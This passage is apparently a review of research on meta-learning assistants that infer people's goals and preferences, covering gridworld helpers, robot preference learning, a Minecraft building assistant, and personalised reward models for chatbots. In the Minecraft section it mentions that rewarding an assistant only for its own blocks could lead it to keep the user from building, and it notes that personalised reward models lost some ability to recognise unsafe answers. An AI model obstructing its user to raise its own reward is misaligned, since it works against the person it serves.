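In a companion experiment in a row of five cells, Woodward and colleagues measured how much the simulated user came to rely on the helper. Twenty objects appeared in each episode, and on average ten were worth collecting. Alone, the simulated user made about 29 moves and scored 5.99. With the helper, it made about four moves and the pair scored 9.29. It even left good objects in the cell next to it, and the helper crossed the row to collect them. This avoids the penalty for a move, but works only with a helper that expects it.

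The other two shape games gave the assistant a reason to seek information. In one, both agents could see only the cells next to them, and the objects lay around the edge of the grid. The assistant stayed close to its partner until the partner's behavior revealed the goal, then collected objects on its own. The pairs averaged 4.7 points, of which the assistant earned 1.9.

In the other, the assistant and the simulated user developed a simple form of question and answer. The world was a short L-shaped corridor with one object. In half of the episodes, the assistant could see for itself whether the object was worth collecting. The user didn't know which kind of episode it was in and lost 0.1 points per move, so it had little reason to volunteer the answer. When the assistant was uncertain, it stepped into the user's view. The user then moved until it could see the object, and took one more step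 towards it only if the object was good. The assistant earned 0.5 points on average, and the user lost 0.1 by moving. If half the objects were good, 0.5 is the most the assistant could have earned.

The reward included nothing specifically for asking, so this result supports the argument that scoring whole episodes can teach an assistant to ask. But the corridor allowed only eight tasks, so Woodward and colleagues had to train and test on the same eight. The signal also depended on timing. An assistant that already knew the object was bad sometimes moved into view later in the episode, and its partner did not respond. A person joining this game would have to discover that stepping into view is a question, but only near the start of an episode.

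### When a person takes the simulated user's place

The fruit game tested whether an assistant could infer the goals of someone it had not trained with. Ten people unfamiliar with the research each played 20 rounds alone and 20 with a trained assistant, in random order, after ten practice rounds of each kind. They averaged 3.8 points alone and 4.2 with the assistant, a statistically significant difference. The simulated user that had trained with the assistant improved more, from 3.9 to 4.6.

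Woodward and colleagues looked for the cause of this difference. In 12% of the rounds with people, the assistant collected only the wrong fruit. Without those rounds, people averaged 4.7, statistically the same as the simulated user. The assistant could therefore work well with people once it had identified the right fruit, but it had difficulty inferring which fruit that was from how they moved.

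A wrong inference lowered people's scores more than a correct one raised them. If people averaged 4.7 points in the 88% of rounds where the assistant inferred the right fruit and 4.2 overall, they must have averaged roughly half a point in the other 12%. (This is only an estimate because the published averages are rounded.) Compared with playing alone, they gained about 0.9 points from a correct inference and lost more than 3 from a wrong one. At those rates, an assistant that chose the wrong fruit in about one round in five would have been no help on average.

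Woodward and colleagues attribute the errors to co-adaptation, in which the assistant and the simulated user adjust to each other during training and develop some habits peculiar to that pair. They had seen this in the game where both agents could see only neighbouring cells. Each pair tended to begin every episode by moving in the same direction, but the direction differed from one training run to the next. An opening step to the left might therefore be routine for an assistant from one run and unfamiliar to an assistant from another. Training doesn't discourage such habits, because they don't reduce the pair's reward as long as both agents follow them.

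They suggest training each assistant with a population of different partners, so that it cannot rely on the habits of one, but they did not test this. They also acknowledge that the assistant can learn from a person only through behaviours that emerged in training, a limit that more partners would loosen but not remove. If no simulated user ever taught by picking up the wrong fruit and stepping back, a person who tried it would probably confuse the assistant.

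Training was also unreliable. In the fruit game, where the assistants saw the grid as an image, 75% of training runs collapsed with the original network design. Each network had to predict a shared reward that depended partly on the unseen actions of a partner that was still learning. A revised design used a joint estimate of future reward during training and left each agent to learn only the effect of its own actions, but 64% of runs still collapsed.

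### Watching before helping

A designer can prevent the helper and user from developing private habits by training the user first. Keurulainen and colleagues did this with the four simulated agents for whom the helper could open walls. The agents learned to walk to their goals before the helper existed and remained unaware of it, so the helper could learn about them only from their ordinary behaviour.

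The helper gained more from reading the layout than from inferring the agent's goal. Keeping the wall always closed gave an average score of −5.85, and keeping it always open gave −5.19 at the usual penalty. A helper that never saw the agent's earlier walks still beat the always-open wall by 0.37 points. It could tell from the layout, for example, that opening the wall was worthwhile when all four goals lay on the far side. Knowing the goal could have added at most another 0.34 points. Watching the earlier walks gave the helper about half of that, or two-thirds if it had first practised predicting the agents' moves.

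Keurulainen and colleagues claim that the helper's capabilities similar to inverse reinforcement learning "arise spontaneously" from meta-learning. In support of this, the helper grouped the agents by goal without being told to, and used the result on new layouts. But inverse reinforcement learning is meant to infer rewards that are new to the observer, and this helper only had to recognise which of four familiar agents it was watching. The study did not test a fifth goal or goals that are rare in training; a 2023 gridworld study examines the latter. The unprompted version was also less dependable, with scores that varied more between training runs (a standard deviation of 0.08) than those of helpers first trained on prediction (0.03 with goal labels).

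### Asking people to compare

Watching someone walk or pick fruit is cheap for that person, but the evidence can be ambiguous. An alternative is to show the person two short clips of a robot's behaviour and ask which is better. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, apply MAML to this kind of feedback. Their system learns a reward model, which predicts a reward for each moment of a clip. If the predicted rewards add up to $r_1$ for one clip and $r_2$ for the other, the model gives the first clip a probability of

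$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred}) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}}$$

of being the preferred one. With totals of 2 and 1, for instance, the probability is 0.73. If the person picks the second clip instead, the inner loop adjusts the weights to raise $r_2$ relative to $r_1$.

The reward models' starting weights came from meta-learning on ten earlier tasks for a simulated robot arm, with 25 variations of each. A script with access to the true reward labelled 6,000 comparisons between clips for every variation, or 1.5 million in all. On a new task, the arm learns by trial and error while the system periodically requests more comparisons. The system trains three reward models and picks pairs of clips on which their predictions differ. After each set of answers, it resets the models to their starting weights and adapts them to all the answers so far. A version that continued training from the latest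 weights did worse.

The number of comparisons depended on the task and on who was answering:

| New task | Comparisons | Source of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Close a window; close a door | 200 each | Script |
| Unlock a door; press a button | 500 each | Script |
| Open a drawer | 1,000 | Script |
| Sweep an object into place | 2,500 | Script |
| Move a point to a hidden position | 36 | Person |
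| Reach a hidden position with a jointed arm | 48 | People |
| Close a window | 64 | Person |
| Close a door | 100 | Person |

In the scripted tests, Hejna and Sadigh allowed one-twentieth of the comparisons used by PEBBLE, an earlier method that learns each task from scratch and had used up to 50,000. The meta-learned version still solved almost all six tasks nearly every time, while PEBBLE learned little with that few comparisons. The count covers only the new task and leaves out the 1.5 million comparisons used in pre-training, which are collected once and shared by later tasks. A script could supply those only because the designers already had reward functions for the earlier tasks.

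The tests with people show that a patient person could supply enough answers, though most of the evidence comes from one expert who knew both the method and the tasks. The expert trained four policies at a time, two with each method, and finished answering after about 22 minutes on the easiest task and an hour on the hardest, including the computer's training time. Three more people with experience of machine learning for robots tried the jointed arm, and the meta-learned version did better than PEBBLE for all three.

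People had trouble answering some questions because the reward models often disagreed most on pairs of clips that looked identical to a person, such as two arm positions a few degrees apart. A measure of information that ignores whether anybody can answer the question will overrate such pairs. Hejna and Sadigh therefore let people skip questions and, for the window and door tasks, drew half of the questions at random. On the jointed-arm task, results began to get worse when a person's answers agreed with the true reward less than 75% of the time.

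Learning from earlier tasks could also hinder the system. The arm can close a door by slamming into it, and PEBBLE made some progress this way with human feedback. The meta-learned rewards instead encouraged the arm to grasp the handle first, which the task did not require. Hejna and Sadigh say pre-training restricted the reward model too much in this case. They expect learning from scratch to work better on a task that differs enough from the earlier ones.

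Hejna and Sadigh also tested the method on a real robot arm, after a script had answered the comparisons in simulation. The arm had to reach one of two hidden positions or push a block to one of two others. On average, the arm ended 6.1 and 5.6 cm from its targets, compared with 10.5 and 12.9 cm with PEBBLE. The block ended 18.8 and 5.6 cm from its targets, compared with 28.0 and 17.3 cm. These averages were closer than PEBBLE's, but none met the paper's definition of success, which was within 2.5 cm for reaching and 5 cm for pushing.

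*Efficient Meta Reinforcement Learning for Preference-based Fast Adaptation* (2022) also combines meta-reinforcement learning with feedback in the form of preferences.

Learning a reward from comparisons suits a robot that will repeat a task many times. The adapted reward model does not specify how the arm should move, so the arm still has to practise. When a person taught it to close the window, they gave 64 comparisons over eight sessions, and the arm practised for 10,000 simulated steps between sessions. The assistant in the fruit game, by contrast, had ten moves to infer the goal and act on it.

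### A house with $10^{400}$ possible plans

Laidlaw and colleagues wanted an assistant that acts within a single episode, as in the fruit game, but helps with goals closer in complexity to those of real users. In their Minecraft game, the user and assistant build a house together in a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 cells, each holding one of ten block types, including air. Only the user can see the plan of the house. The pair gains a point for each change that brings the building closer to the plan and loses a point for each change that takes it further away.

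If all $10^{400}$ possible goals were equally likely, identifying the right one would take about 1,300 yes-or-no answers. The assistant can infer the goal from much less evidence because houses follow regular patterns. Someone who has laid half of a rectangular foundation probably wants the other half, and a wall usually continues at the same height. Laidlaw and colleagues took the training plans from a collection of houses that people had built in Minecraft, and kept some of the houses aside for testing.

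The researchers first trained the assistant with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, using a network with memory. As in the fruit game, a single network had to learn from the reward both what the user wanted and what to do about it. Most of the blocks the assistant placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to place hardly any and ended up contributing nothing. Its reward also depended on the simulated user's moves, and it could lose a point even when its guess about the plan was sensible. The researchers then removed the memory, rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks, and added a training signal for choosing the right type of block. These changes helped slightly, but the researchers warn that rewarding an assistant only for its own blocks could encourage it to keep the user from building.

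AssistanceZero, the paper's own method, separates predicting from acting. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero can work out the result of any move from the rules, but an assistant can't because the next state depends on what the user does and the reward depends on the hidden plan. AssistanceZero's network therefore also uses the history so far to predict the user's next action and the probability of each block type in each cell of the finished house. With 1,100 cells and ten block types, the house prediction requires 11,000 probabilities instead of a list of $10^{400}$ plans.

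This is enough to estimate the value of placing a block. If the network gives a cell an 80% chance of being wood and a 20% chance of being empty, placing wood there is worth $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$ points on average. But separate probabilities for each cell leave out how cells depend on each other. If the wall is equally likely to be three or four blocks high, every cell in the fourth row gets a probability of one half, which doesn't show that the row's blocks are either all there or all missing. The network can account for this only when new evidence arrives, by changing its predictions for the whole row at once.

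To choose a move, the program simulates possible continuations. It picks an action for the assistant, draws a response from its predictions of the user, and scores the result by averaging over its predictions of the plan. It repeats this until it reaches a situation it has not yet considered, then uses the network's estimate of how well things will go from there. During training, it ran 100 of these simulations for each move and favoured the actions that the search had chosen most often. The network then learned to imitate the search and to predict the user's actions, the future reward and the true plan. The designers know the plan in every training episode, so they can correct each prediction directly instead of judging it from the score later.

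With a simulated user that had learned by imitating people, the results on new houses were:

| Assistant | Share of the house built by the assistant | Building actions by the user | House completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 200 | 70.8% |
| PPO with memory | 0.0% | 203 | 71.6% |
| Best version of PPO | 7.2% | 191 | 74.1% |
| AssistanceZero | 27.0% | 158 | 79.8% |

The search mattered mainly in training. When Laidlaw and colleagues switched it off for the test and let the network choose moves directly, the results were the same. When they removed the network's memory, the assistant placed about as many wrong blocks as right ones. The network also tended to predict that every house would look like the most recent ones in its training. A penalty for departing from its earlier predictions reduced this tendency. In a smaller comparison, the assistant built 25% of the house with the penalty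 and 18% without it.

Laidlaw and colleagues present AssistanceZero as a method for solving assistance games, not as meta-learning, but its training has the same two loops as the fruit game. The tasks are house plans, and the network adapts through its memory. Because the houses used for testing are unseen, this is also a stronger test of inference than the fruit game, which had only two goals, both familiar. AssistanceZero adds direct training on goals and search to the memory-based designs. The experiments don't fully separate the effects of these two additions, though adding a goal-prediction task to PPO did not improve on the best version of PPO.

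### Which simulated user makes a good teacher?

AssistanceZero trains the assistant with a fixed simulated user, so the two cannot develop conventions that only they share. The assistant can still learn to depend on that user's peculiarities. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight simulated users to see which kind was most like real players. They recorded 18 building sessions by five people, and in half of the sessions an experienced player acted as the assistant.

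Two of the simulated users had learned by reinforcement learning to build as efficiently as possible, and they did not build like real players. After three minutes, they had finished 79% and 82% of a house, while real players had finished 25%. They also predicted people's next actions poorly. Simulated users that imitated the recordings predicted people much better but built too slowly, because small errors accumulated. The best of these had finished 9% after three minutes. A third kind used the imitation as a starting point for a search, which kept its choices humanlike while making it better at the task. When trained on all the recordings, it had finished 26% after three minutes and predicted people's actions nearly as well as the pure imitators.

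The researchers then trained an assistant with each simulated user and tested it with all the others. The simulated users that combined imitation and search produced the best assistants, and the efficient builders produced the worst. An assistant trained only with a near-perfect simulated user may treat every move as purposeful and infer too much from people's detours and mistakes. The fruit-game assistant had learned from such a partner, trained purely on reward, although the assistant's errors may have had other causes too.

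Laidlaw and colleagues used the best simulated user to compare their assistant, AssistanceZero, with two that learned from examples. The first, similar to the autocomplete tools that programmers use, had learned to predict a builder's next action without seeing the plan, and acted when it was confident. The second was the same model trained further on recorded moves by the experienced human assistant, much as companies train a chatbot on example answers. The simulated user took 245 building actions alone, 240 with the first assistant, 241 with the second, and 179 with AssistanceZero.

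The second of these had few examples of good assistance to learn from, as only half of the 18 recordings included the human assistant, although the researchers tried 540 combinations of training settings for it. They did not build a version trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind most chatbots, so the study does not test their claim that assistance games improve on it. That method usually compares single responses, and it is hard to say whether one step to the left is more helpful than one step up.

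In the final test, sixteen people each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it once alone and once with each of three assistants: one trained on recorded moves, AssistanceZero, and an expert human. The order of these four rounds varied, and participants didn't know which assistant they had. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they rated the assistant trained on recorded moves 1.7 on average, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

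Participants were most impressed by how the assistant responded to corrections. In one case, it had built the walls too tall, and when the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others. It had no separate rule for corrections and treated the broken block as evidence about the plan, like any other action. In training, such evidence had usually applied to neighbouring blocks as well. This makes the assistant easy to correct, as long as it interprets the correction correctly.

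### What has scaled, and what has not

The number of possible goals has grown from two to $10^{400}$ without requiring more training moves. The fruit-game pairs trained for about 40 million moves, while AssistanceZero's training settings amount to about 8 million. Each AssistanceZero move took far more computation because of the search, but it also gave the network more information to learn from. A fruit-game episode ended with a score, whereas every position in a Minecraft episode came with the correct answer for 1,100 cells. Those answers are available only where designers can specify the whole goal, as they can for a house plan.

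Theoretical guarantees cover smaller problems. The 63% guarantee that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved in 2026 takes many rounds to reach. Over $T$ rounds, the total shortfall from that level grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$, so the average shortfall per round shrinks as $T^{-1/4}$, and halving the guaranteed average takes 16 times as many rounds. The algorithms' running time is polynomial in the number of actions and hidden states, but with $10^{400}$ hidden states they would never finish. The guarantee also assumes that the user follows an algorithm of their own, while the people in the fruit game and in Minecraft played as they liked.

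Laidlaw and colleagues outline how their approach might extend to chatbots. The goals would be written descriptions of tasks, one language model would play the user, and another would judge at the end of the conversation whether the assistant had completed the task. They have not built this. Its success would depend on how closely the simulated user resembled real users, and it could differ from them in many more ways in a conversation than in a building game.

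The tests with people have been small. Ten people played the fruit game, four gave feedback to simulated robots and sixteen built houses, each for at most one session. The Minecraft assistant learned how human builders behave from five people. In all of these experiments, the user's goal stayed the same throughout the task.

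## Does meta-learning help language models fit individual users?

Chatbot users rarely have a detailed plan that designers could check the chatbot's answers against. Companies can instead collect choices, in which a user sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. To apply meta-learning, researchers treat each user as a task and split that user's choices into a support set and a query set. This requires a dataset that records who made each choice, which ordinary training on human feedback doesn't need because it pools the choices.

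Researchers usually assume that users choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, which Hejna and Sadigh applied to clips of a robot. For a chatbot, the reward model gives a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ the score $r(x, y)$, and the probability that the user prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Unlike a shared reward model, a personalised one can give the same response different scores for different users.

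### Two numbers per user

Training a separate reward model for each user would take far more choices than most people will provide. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, therefore let users differ in only a few numbers. Their method, Meta Reward Modeling, computes user $i$'s reward as a weighted sum of $K$ base reward functions:

$$r_i(x, y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{i,k}\, \phi_k(x, y).$$

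All users share the base functions $\phi_k$, and only the weights $w_{i,k}$ are specific to each user. In the main experiments $K$ was 2, so the model had to represent each person's taste with two numbers.

The base functions are learned in training and may not be interpretable to a person. Suppose there are two, one measuring a response's detail and the other its friendliness. Response A scores 2 for detail and 0 for friendliness, while response B scores 0 and 1. If both weights start at 0.5, A's reward is 1 and B's is 0.5, so the predicted chance that the user prefers A is 62%. If the user picks B, one inner-loop step of size 0.5 changes the weight on detail to −0.12 and the weight on friendliness to 0.81, which raises the predicted chance of B from 38% to 74%. The new weights also apply to every later prompt from this user.

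The outer loop follows MAML and adjusts both the base functions and the shared starting weights. For a new user, the system takes one or a few gradient steps from those weights and stores the result.

Averaging over users in the outer loop would favour people with common tastes, so Cai and colleagues give extra weight to users whom the adapted model still fits badly. If $L_i$ is a user's loss on the query set, they multiply it by

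$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(L_i - \tau)/\gamma}},$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold set from the losses in the current batch and $\gamma$ controls how sharply the weight rises. With $\gamma = 0.5$, as in the experiments, and two users whose losses are 0.25 below and 0.25 above the threshold, the multipliers are 0.38 and 0.62. A high loss can mean that a user has unusual tastes or that their choices are inconsistent, and the formula cannot tell these apart. Pushing the emphasis further did not help. When Cai and colleagues set the threshold to single out the hardest tenth of users, accuracy fell overall and even among the worst-served users.

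### Results with real annotators

Cai and colleagues tested the method on two datasets of choices by real people. One, PRISM, contains conversations with language models, and they used 1,287 participants with about six conversations each. The other contains 40 annotators' choices between two summaries of a Reddit post. They left half of the people in each dataset out of training. For each of these people, the system adapted to some of their choices (about three conversations in PRISM, 50 pairs of summaries in the Reddit data) and predicted the rest.

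One of the rival methods was variational preference learning, which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024. It is a latent-variable method of the kind described earlier: the encoder infers $z$ from the user's past choices, and the decoder computes rewards from the response and $z$. The table shows average accuracy on unseen users, where guessing would score 50%:

| Reward model | PRISM | Reddit summaries |
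|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model, no further training | 59.5% | 62.6% |
| One shared model trained on everyone's choices | 64.2% | 67.8% |
| Variational preference learning | 64.0% | 67.7% |
| Meta Reward Modeling | 64.9% | 69.0% |

On PRISM, learning what people in general preferred raised the existing reward model's accuracy by 4.7 percentage points. Learning what each person preferred added another 0.7 points, or seven more correct predictions per thousand, but the models still chose the wrong response about 35% of the time. The study tested only predictions about existing responses, and no one read responses written with the help of these rewards.

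The 0.7-point difference could be due to chance. Results varied between random splits of the users, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points for Meta Reward Modeling and 0.6 for the shared model. Another method, which writes a description of the user and fine-tunes a language model to judge using that description, reached 64.5%. Cai and colleagues report statistically significant gains only for a version of their method that scored 65.2%, and that version started from a newer reward model than the rival methods did.

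The benefit of meta-learning was clearer when Cai and colleagues removed it from the method. When they fitted each user's weights independently, with no learned start, accuracy on PRISM fell to 63.1%, below the shared model. Personalising from a handful of choices can therefore reduce accuracy, because the weights fit accidents in those choices. Meta-learning added 1.8 points, of which 1.1 only brought accuracy back to the shared model's level. A version that replaced the weighted sum with a single network, adapted as a whole to each user, scored 63.8%, also below the shared model.

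The effect of adding base functions is another clue to how much the model personalises. A model with only one base function makes the same choices for nearly every user, because a user's weight scales all the scores without changing which response ranks higher, unless the weight is negative and reverses every ranking. Cai and colleagues found that adding a second base function brought a slight improvement and that adding more brought no noticeable gain, so most of the accuracy must come from what users share.

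The tenth of unseen PRISM users with the lowest accuracy averaged 37.9%, well below chance. Selecting the worst scores on short tests produces low numbers by itself, so this figure doesn't show that the model predicts the reverse of their preferences. If every user had ten test pairs and the model were 65% accurate for all of them, the lowest-scoring tenth would still average about 37%. The figure is more useful for comparing methods on the same test. It was 37.2% without the extra weight on hard-to-fit users, and 36.1% without meta-learning. The extra weight therefore did little for the users it was meant to help, and these data don't show how many of them have preferences that the model actually predicts poorly.

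### Training the chatbot itself

*FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) uses few-shot preference optimisation to train the language model that writes responses, whereas a personalised reward model only scores them. The user's past choices go into the prompt, and the model adapts to the user in context.

The method avoids a separate reward model by treating the language model's own probabilities as rewards. A response's reward is

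$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed copy from before this training, and $\beta$ sets the scale. The reward is positive if training has made the response more likely. For each training user, the model sees a few choices and then a new pair of responses, and the outer loop raises the reward of the one that this user preferred relative to the other. In an extended version, the model first writes a description of the user from the choices and then answers with that description in view.

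Meta-learning across users takes far more users than researchers can easily recruit, so Singh and colleagues had language models invent them, generating over a million choices. For general questions, they created 1,500 personas from combinations of age, region and gender, and had a model choose between responses as each persona would. Many personas lacked the details needed to settle a choice. A persona with no specified diet, for example, might prefer vegan cakes in one pair and a steakhouse in the next. The researchers then had a model pick one answer at random and add a matching detail to the persona to keep later choices consistent. They also discarded choices that changed when the order of the two responses was reversed, and regenerated data if users disagreed with each other too much.

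On new simulated users and new questions, a language model judged responses in the light of each persona. These are the shares of comparisons that each method won against the original model, a version of Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters:

| Method | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| Original model with the user's past choices in the prompt | 63.2% |
| Variational preference learning | 67.3% |
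| Training on pooled choices, no personalisation | 72.4% |
| Few-shot preference optimisation | 82.6% |
| The same, writing a description of the user first | 90.3% |
| Original model given the true persona | 90.9% |

Among simulated users, meta-learning beat both pooled training and simple prompting by a wide margin. Variational preference learning again did worse than a method with no personalisation, but in both studies it was a baseline, which researchers have less reason to tune carefully than their own method.

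Singh and colleagues also ran a study with 50 people. Each person chose between responses to nine questions, then compared personalised responses with a baseline's on 11 more. People preferred the personalised response in 68.2% of comparisons with the original model and 72.3% of comparisons with a model fine-tuned on varied responses from the same dataset. The researchers kept length, formatting and the number of viewpoints similar across responses, so differences in these are unlikely to explain the result.

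But the study with people left out the most informative comparisons, which were with a model trained on pooled choices and with the original model given each participant's nine choices in its prompt. With simulated users, pooled training won 72.4% of comparisons against the original model without any information about the individual. The 68.2% win rate with people could therefore come largely from responses that most people like better. Nine choices between two options can also distinguish at most $2^9 = 512$ kinds of user.

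In an appendix, Singh and colleagues report that their method predicts choices in the PRISM dataset with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 61.7% for pooled training. No method that Cai and colleagues tried on PRISM got much above 65%. The appendix describes the test in only a few sentences, too few to explain a difference this large.

### Imitating an ideal learner

An advantage of simulated users is that researchers can compute what an ideal assistant would have inferred about them. Qiu, Sha and colleagues used such calculations to create training examples in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025). Their task is the flight recommendation game described earlier, with five rounds per user and three flights per round. For each feature, a simulated user strongly or weakly prefers high or low values, or has no preference, which gives 624 possible users.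 After each round, the assistant learns which flight the user wanted.

A Bayesian assistant that starts with all 624 users equally likely recommends the right flight 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. Language models without special training mostly failed to learn from the user's choices. Gemma 2, with 9 billion parameters, stayed at 37%, slightly above the 33% expected from guessing. Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 45% to 51%, and Llama 3, with 70 billion parameters, rose from 45% to 58%. Neither step-by-step reasoning nor extending the game to 30 rounds helped the models much. People who took the assistant's role improved from 39% to 47%.

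Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned three smaller models in two ways. In "oracle teaching", the model imitated an assistant that always recommended the flight the user wanted. In "Bayesian teaching", it imitated the Bayesian assistant, including its mistakes. Gemma's accuracy after five rounds rose to 61% with oracle teaching and 76% with Bayesian teaching. Bayesian teaching also led to higher accuracy than oracle teaching in the other two models.

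A Bayesian teacher that sometimes makes mistakes works better than an oracle that is always right. In the early rounds, the oracle's answers depend on preferences that no assistant could yet have inferred. By the argument of Ortega and colleagues, a model with enough oracle examples should still arrive at Bayesian predictions, because answers that the evidence doesn't yet support average out. The Bayesian teacher has already done this averaging, so each of its examples shows what the evidence so far supports. This is probably why a model needs less data to learn from it.

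The skill carried over to tasks outside the training set. Models trained only on flights scored 59% to 66% on choosing hotels, compared with 36% to 41% before training. Gemma improved from 54% to 73% on a shopping task with real product descriptions, for which nobody had built a Bayesian assistant. This is close to the original hope for meta-learning, although the shoppers were simulated.

In a test with 500 people, each participant stated their preferences about flights and then chose one flight in each of five rounds. The fine-tuned models improved from round to round. Those trained with the Bayesian teacher consistently did better than those trained with the oracle, and better than the Bayesian assistant, which assumed that choices always follow preferences. But the models without fine-tuning predicted people's choices well after a single round, although they did not improve afterwards,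 and Bayesian teaching beat them in only some of the three model families. Every system was less accurate with people than with simulated users.

Two differences between people and the simulated users explain most of this. The simulation made every set of preferences equally common, so as many users wanted expensive flights as cheap ones. Most real travellers want cheap flights, and a model can guess this from its training text without learning anything about the individual. The simulated users also always chose according to their preferences, while people sometimes chose flights that contradicted what they had just said they wanted. For participants who were perfectly consistent, Bayesian teaching did much better than no training. Simulations like this one make adapting to individuals look more valuable than it is, because they leave out the shared tastes a model could rely on instead and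 the inconsistency that limits what it can learn.

### How much is there to personalise?

In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) suggest measuring how much personalisation could help before building anything. The most it can add is the gap between how often a shared model predicts users' choices correctly and how often users repeat their own choices. Dong and colleagues doubt that people agree with their own earlier choices more than 90% of the time.

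One study compared eight methods on three datasets. In the first, simulated users had deliberately opposed tastes in expertise, informativeness and style, and the majority's choice matched each user's own only 51% to 59% of the time. In the second, eight existing reward models stood in for users, and the match ranged from 33% to 93%. The third, the only one from real people, contained the five busiest annotators' choices between summaries of Reddit posts. The majority's choice matched theirs 81% to 87% of the time, though this is somewhat inflated because each annotator's own vote counts towards the majority. If no model could match more than 90% of these annotators' choices, a perfect personalised model could beat a perfect model of the majority by between three and nine percentage points.

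In tests by Cai and colleagues, reward models predicted annotators' choices between Reddit summaries with at most 70% accuracy. Their group of annotators was larger, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but there seems to be more to gain from learning what makes a good summary in general than from learning how annotators differ. Learning how people differ could easily help more on questions where they truly disagree.

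Performance differed most between methods where users disagreed most, by up to 36%. A separate reward model for each user was hard to beat when there was plenty of data. Methods that also learned from other users improved on it by up to 6%. Dong and colleagues found that meta-learning methods adapted better to new users. This fits the results on PRISM, where starting from scratch was worse than not personalising.

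They also checked whether personalised reward models kept their general abilities, using a benchmark that tests whether a reward model gives higher scores to sound reasoning and safe answers. Some scores fell by as much as 20%. A user's choices about style contain little information about safety, so adapting a model to those choices does not specifically preserve its ability to recognise unsafe answers. The gains are small, and an average improvement of one point in predicting taste would hardly justify a much larger loss in recognising unsafe answers. Cai and colleagues did not build any safety constraint into Meta Reward Modeling and suggest combining it with a shared safety model. A later section discusses whether an assistant should follow a harmful preference that it has inferred correctly.

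### The right history and the wrong one

*Prompt-Space Meta-Learning Does Not Transfer Across Users*, a September 2026 preprint by Byrne, Dylan and colleagues, challenges the idea that meta-learning across users teaches a system to adapt at all. The researchers could not change the language model's weights, as is the case for most customers of AI companies, so the system could store what it learned only in the prompt.

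In the inner loop, the model reads a user's history together with an "adaptation prompt" that explains how to draw conclusions from it. It then writes a short profile with a summary of preferences, a few examples and some rules. This profile is included in the prompt whenever the model answers for that user. In the outer loop, the same model receives cases where the profiles led to wrong predictions and uses them to rewrite the adaptation prompt, which all users share. Versions that do no worse on a small sample of training users are then tested on 30 other users, and the version that performs best on them becomes the final prompt.

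The model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, had to predict which of 15 categories a user would assign to a news article, and how many stars, from one to five, a user would give a product. Each task used 40 users for training and 200 others for the final test.

| Method | News categories: accuracy | Product ratings: average error in stars |
|---|---|---|
| No information about the user | 64.5% | 0.500 |
| Profile of a random other user | 66.5% | 0.565 |
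| Original, hand-written adaptation prompt | 77.5% | 0.400 |
| Evolved adaptation prompt | 76.5% | 0.425 |
| Prompt evolved on mismatched histories | 74.0% | 0.425 |
| The user's 20 most relevant past examples | 79.0% | 0.250 |

The evolved prompt was no better than the hand-written one it started from, with differences well within chance on both tasks. Evolution therefore contributed nothing to the evolved prompt's 12-point gain over no personalisation on news categories. If Byrne and colleagues had compared the evolved prompt only with no personalisation, that gain would have made it look like a success.

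Their other control tested whether the evolution had learned from the link between a user's history and that user's answers. They repeated the whole training process with shuffled histories, so that the model wrote each training user's profile from a stranger's history but had to predict the original user's answers. Such training can still improve a prompt's wording, but it cannot teach the model how a person's past relates to their future. When tested with the correct histories, the resulting prompt did not differ significantly from the properly trained one on either task.

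Byrne and colleagues attribute this to what they call meta-objective collapse. The evolution was guided by a score averaged over users, and they argue that this score barely depended on whether the model was given the right user's history. For the 30 users in the selection test, the model with the evolved prompt predicted 83.3% of news categories correctly from their own histories and 80.0% from other people's. Because using the right history raised the score so little, the optimiser had almost no signal for improving how the prompt used it.

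The data do not fully support this explanation. The comparison used two questions per user, or 60 in all, so the difference is only two answers, and the confidence interval runs from −5 to nearly +12 points. The test with 200 users suggests the opposite, at least for profiles written with a fixed instruction. Profiles written by one such method from the user's own history gave 74.5% on news categories, compared with 66.5% for profiles of random strangers, and predicted ratings were worse with a stranger's profile than with no profile. The right history clearly matters when the model uses it. A more cautious conclusion is that 40 training users and a selection test of 30 were too few to find a better way of using it, especially when the hand-written prompt was already good. In another comparison, the prompt version that scored highest in the selection test, at 87.2%, scored only 75.5% with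 new users.

The large difference in the study was between profiles and examples. Putting 20 of the user's own past ratings into the prompt required no training and reduced the average error from 0.425 to 0.250 stars, which was highly significant. A profile might describe a user as "generous but critical of poor quality", while the ratings show how bad a product has to be before this user gives it three stars. On news categories, the advantage of examples over the evolved prompt was not significant.

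### Why claims of adaptation need this control

Accuracy alone can't establish that a system adapts. Suppose that 80% of users want short answers, and that a user's history always reveals which kind they want. A system that ignores histories and always chooses the short answer is right 80% of the time, while a system that follows the history is always right. If each system is given a random stranger's history instead, the first still scores 80%, but the second drops to $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 68\%$. Any system that uses what it knows about the individual must do worse with somebody else's history, and the size of the drop shows how much the system relied on that knowledge.

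Swapping histories at the time of use tests whether the system adapts, but not whether meta-learning gave it that ability, since a language model can use examples in its prompt without any meta-learning. Swapping histories during training, as Byrne and colleagues did, tests this. If a system trained on mismatched histories does as well as one trained on matched histories, then it learned something other than adaptation from the training, such as a better style of answer.

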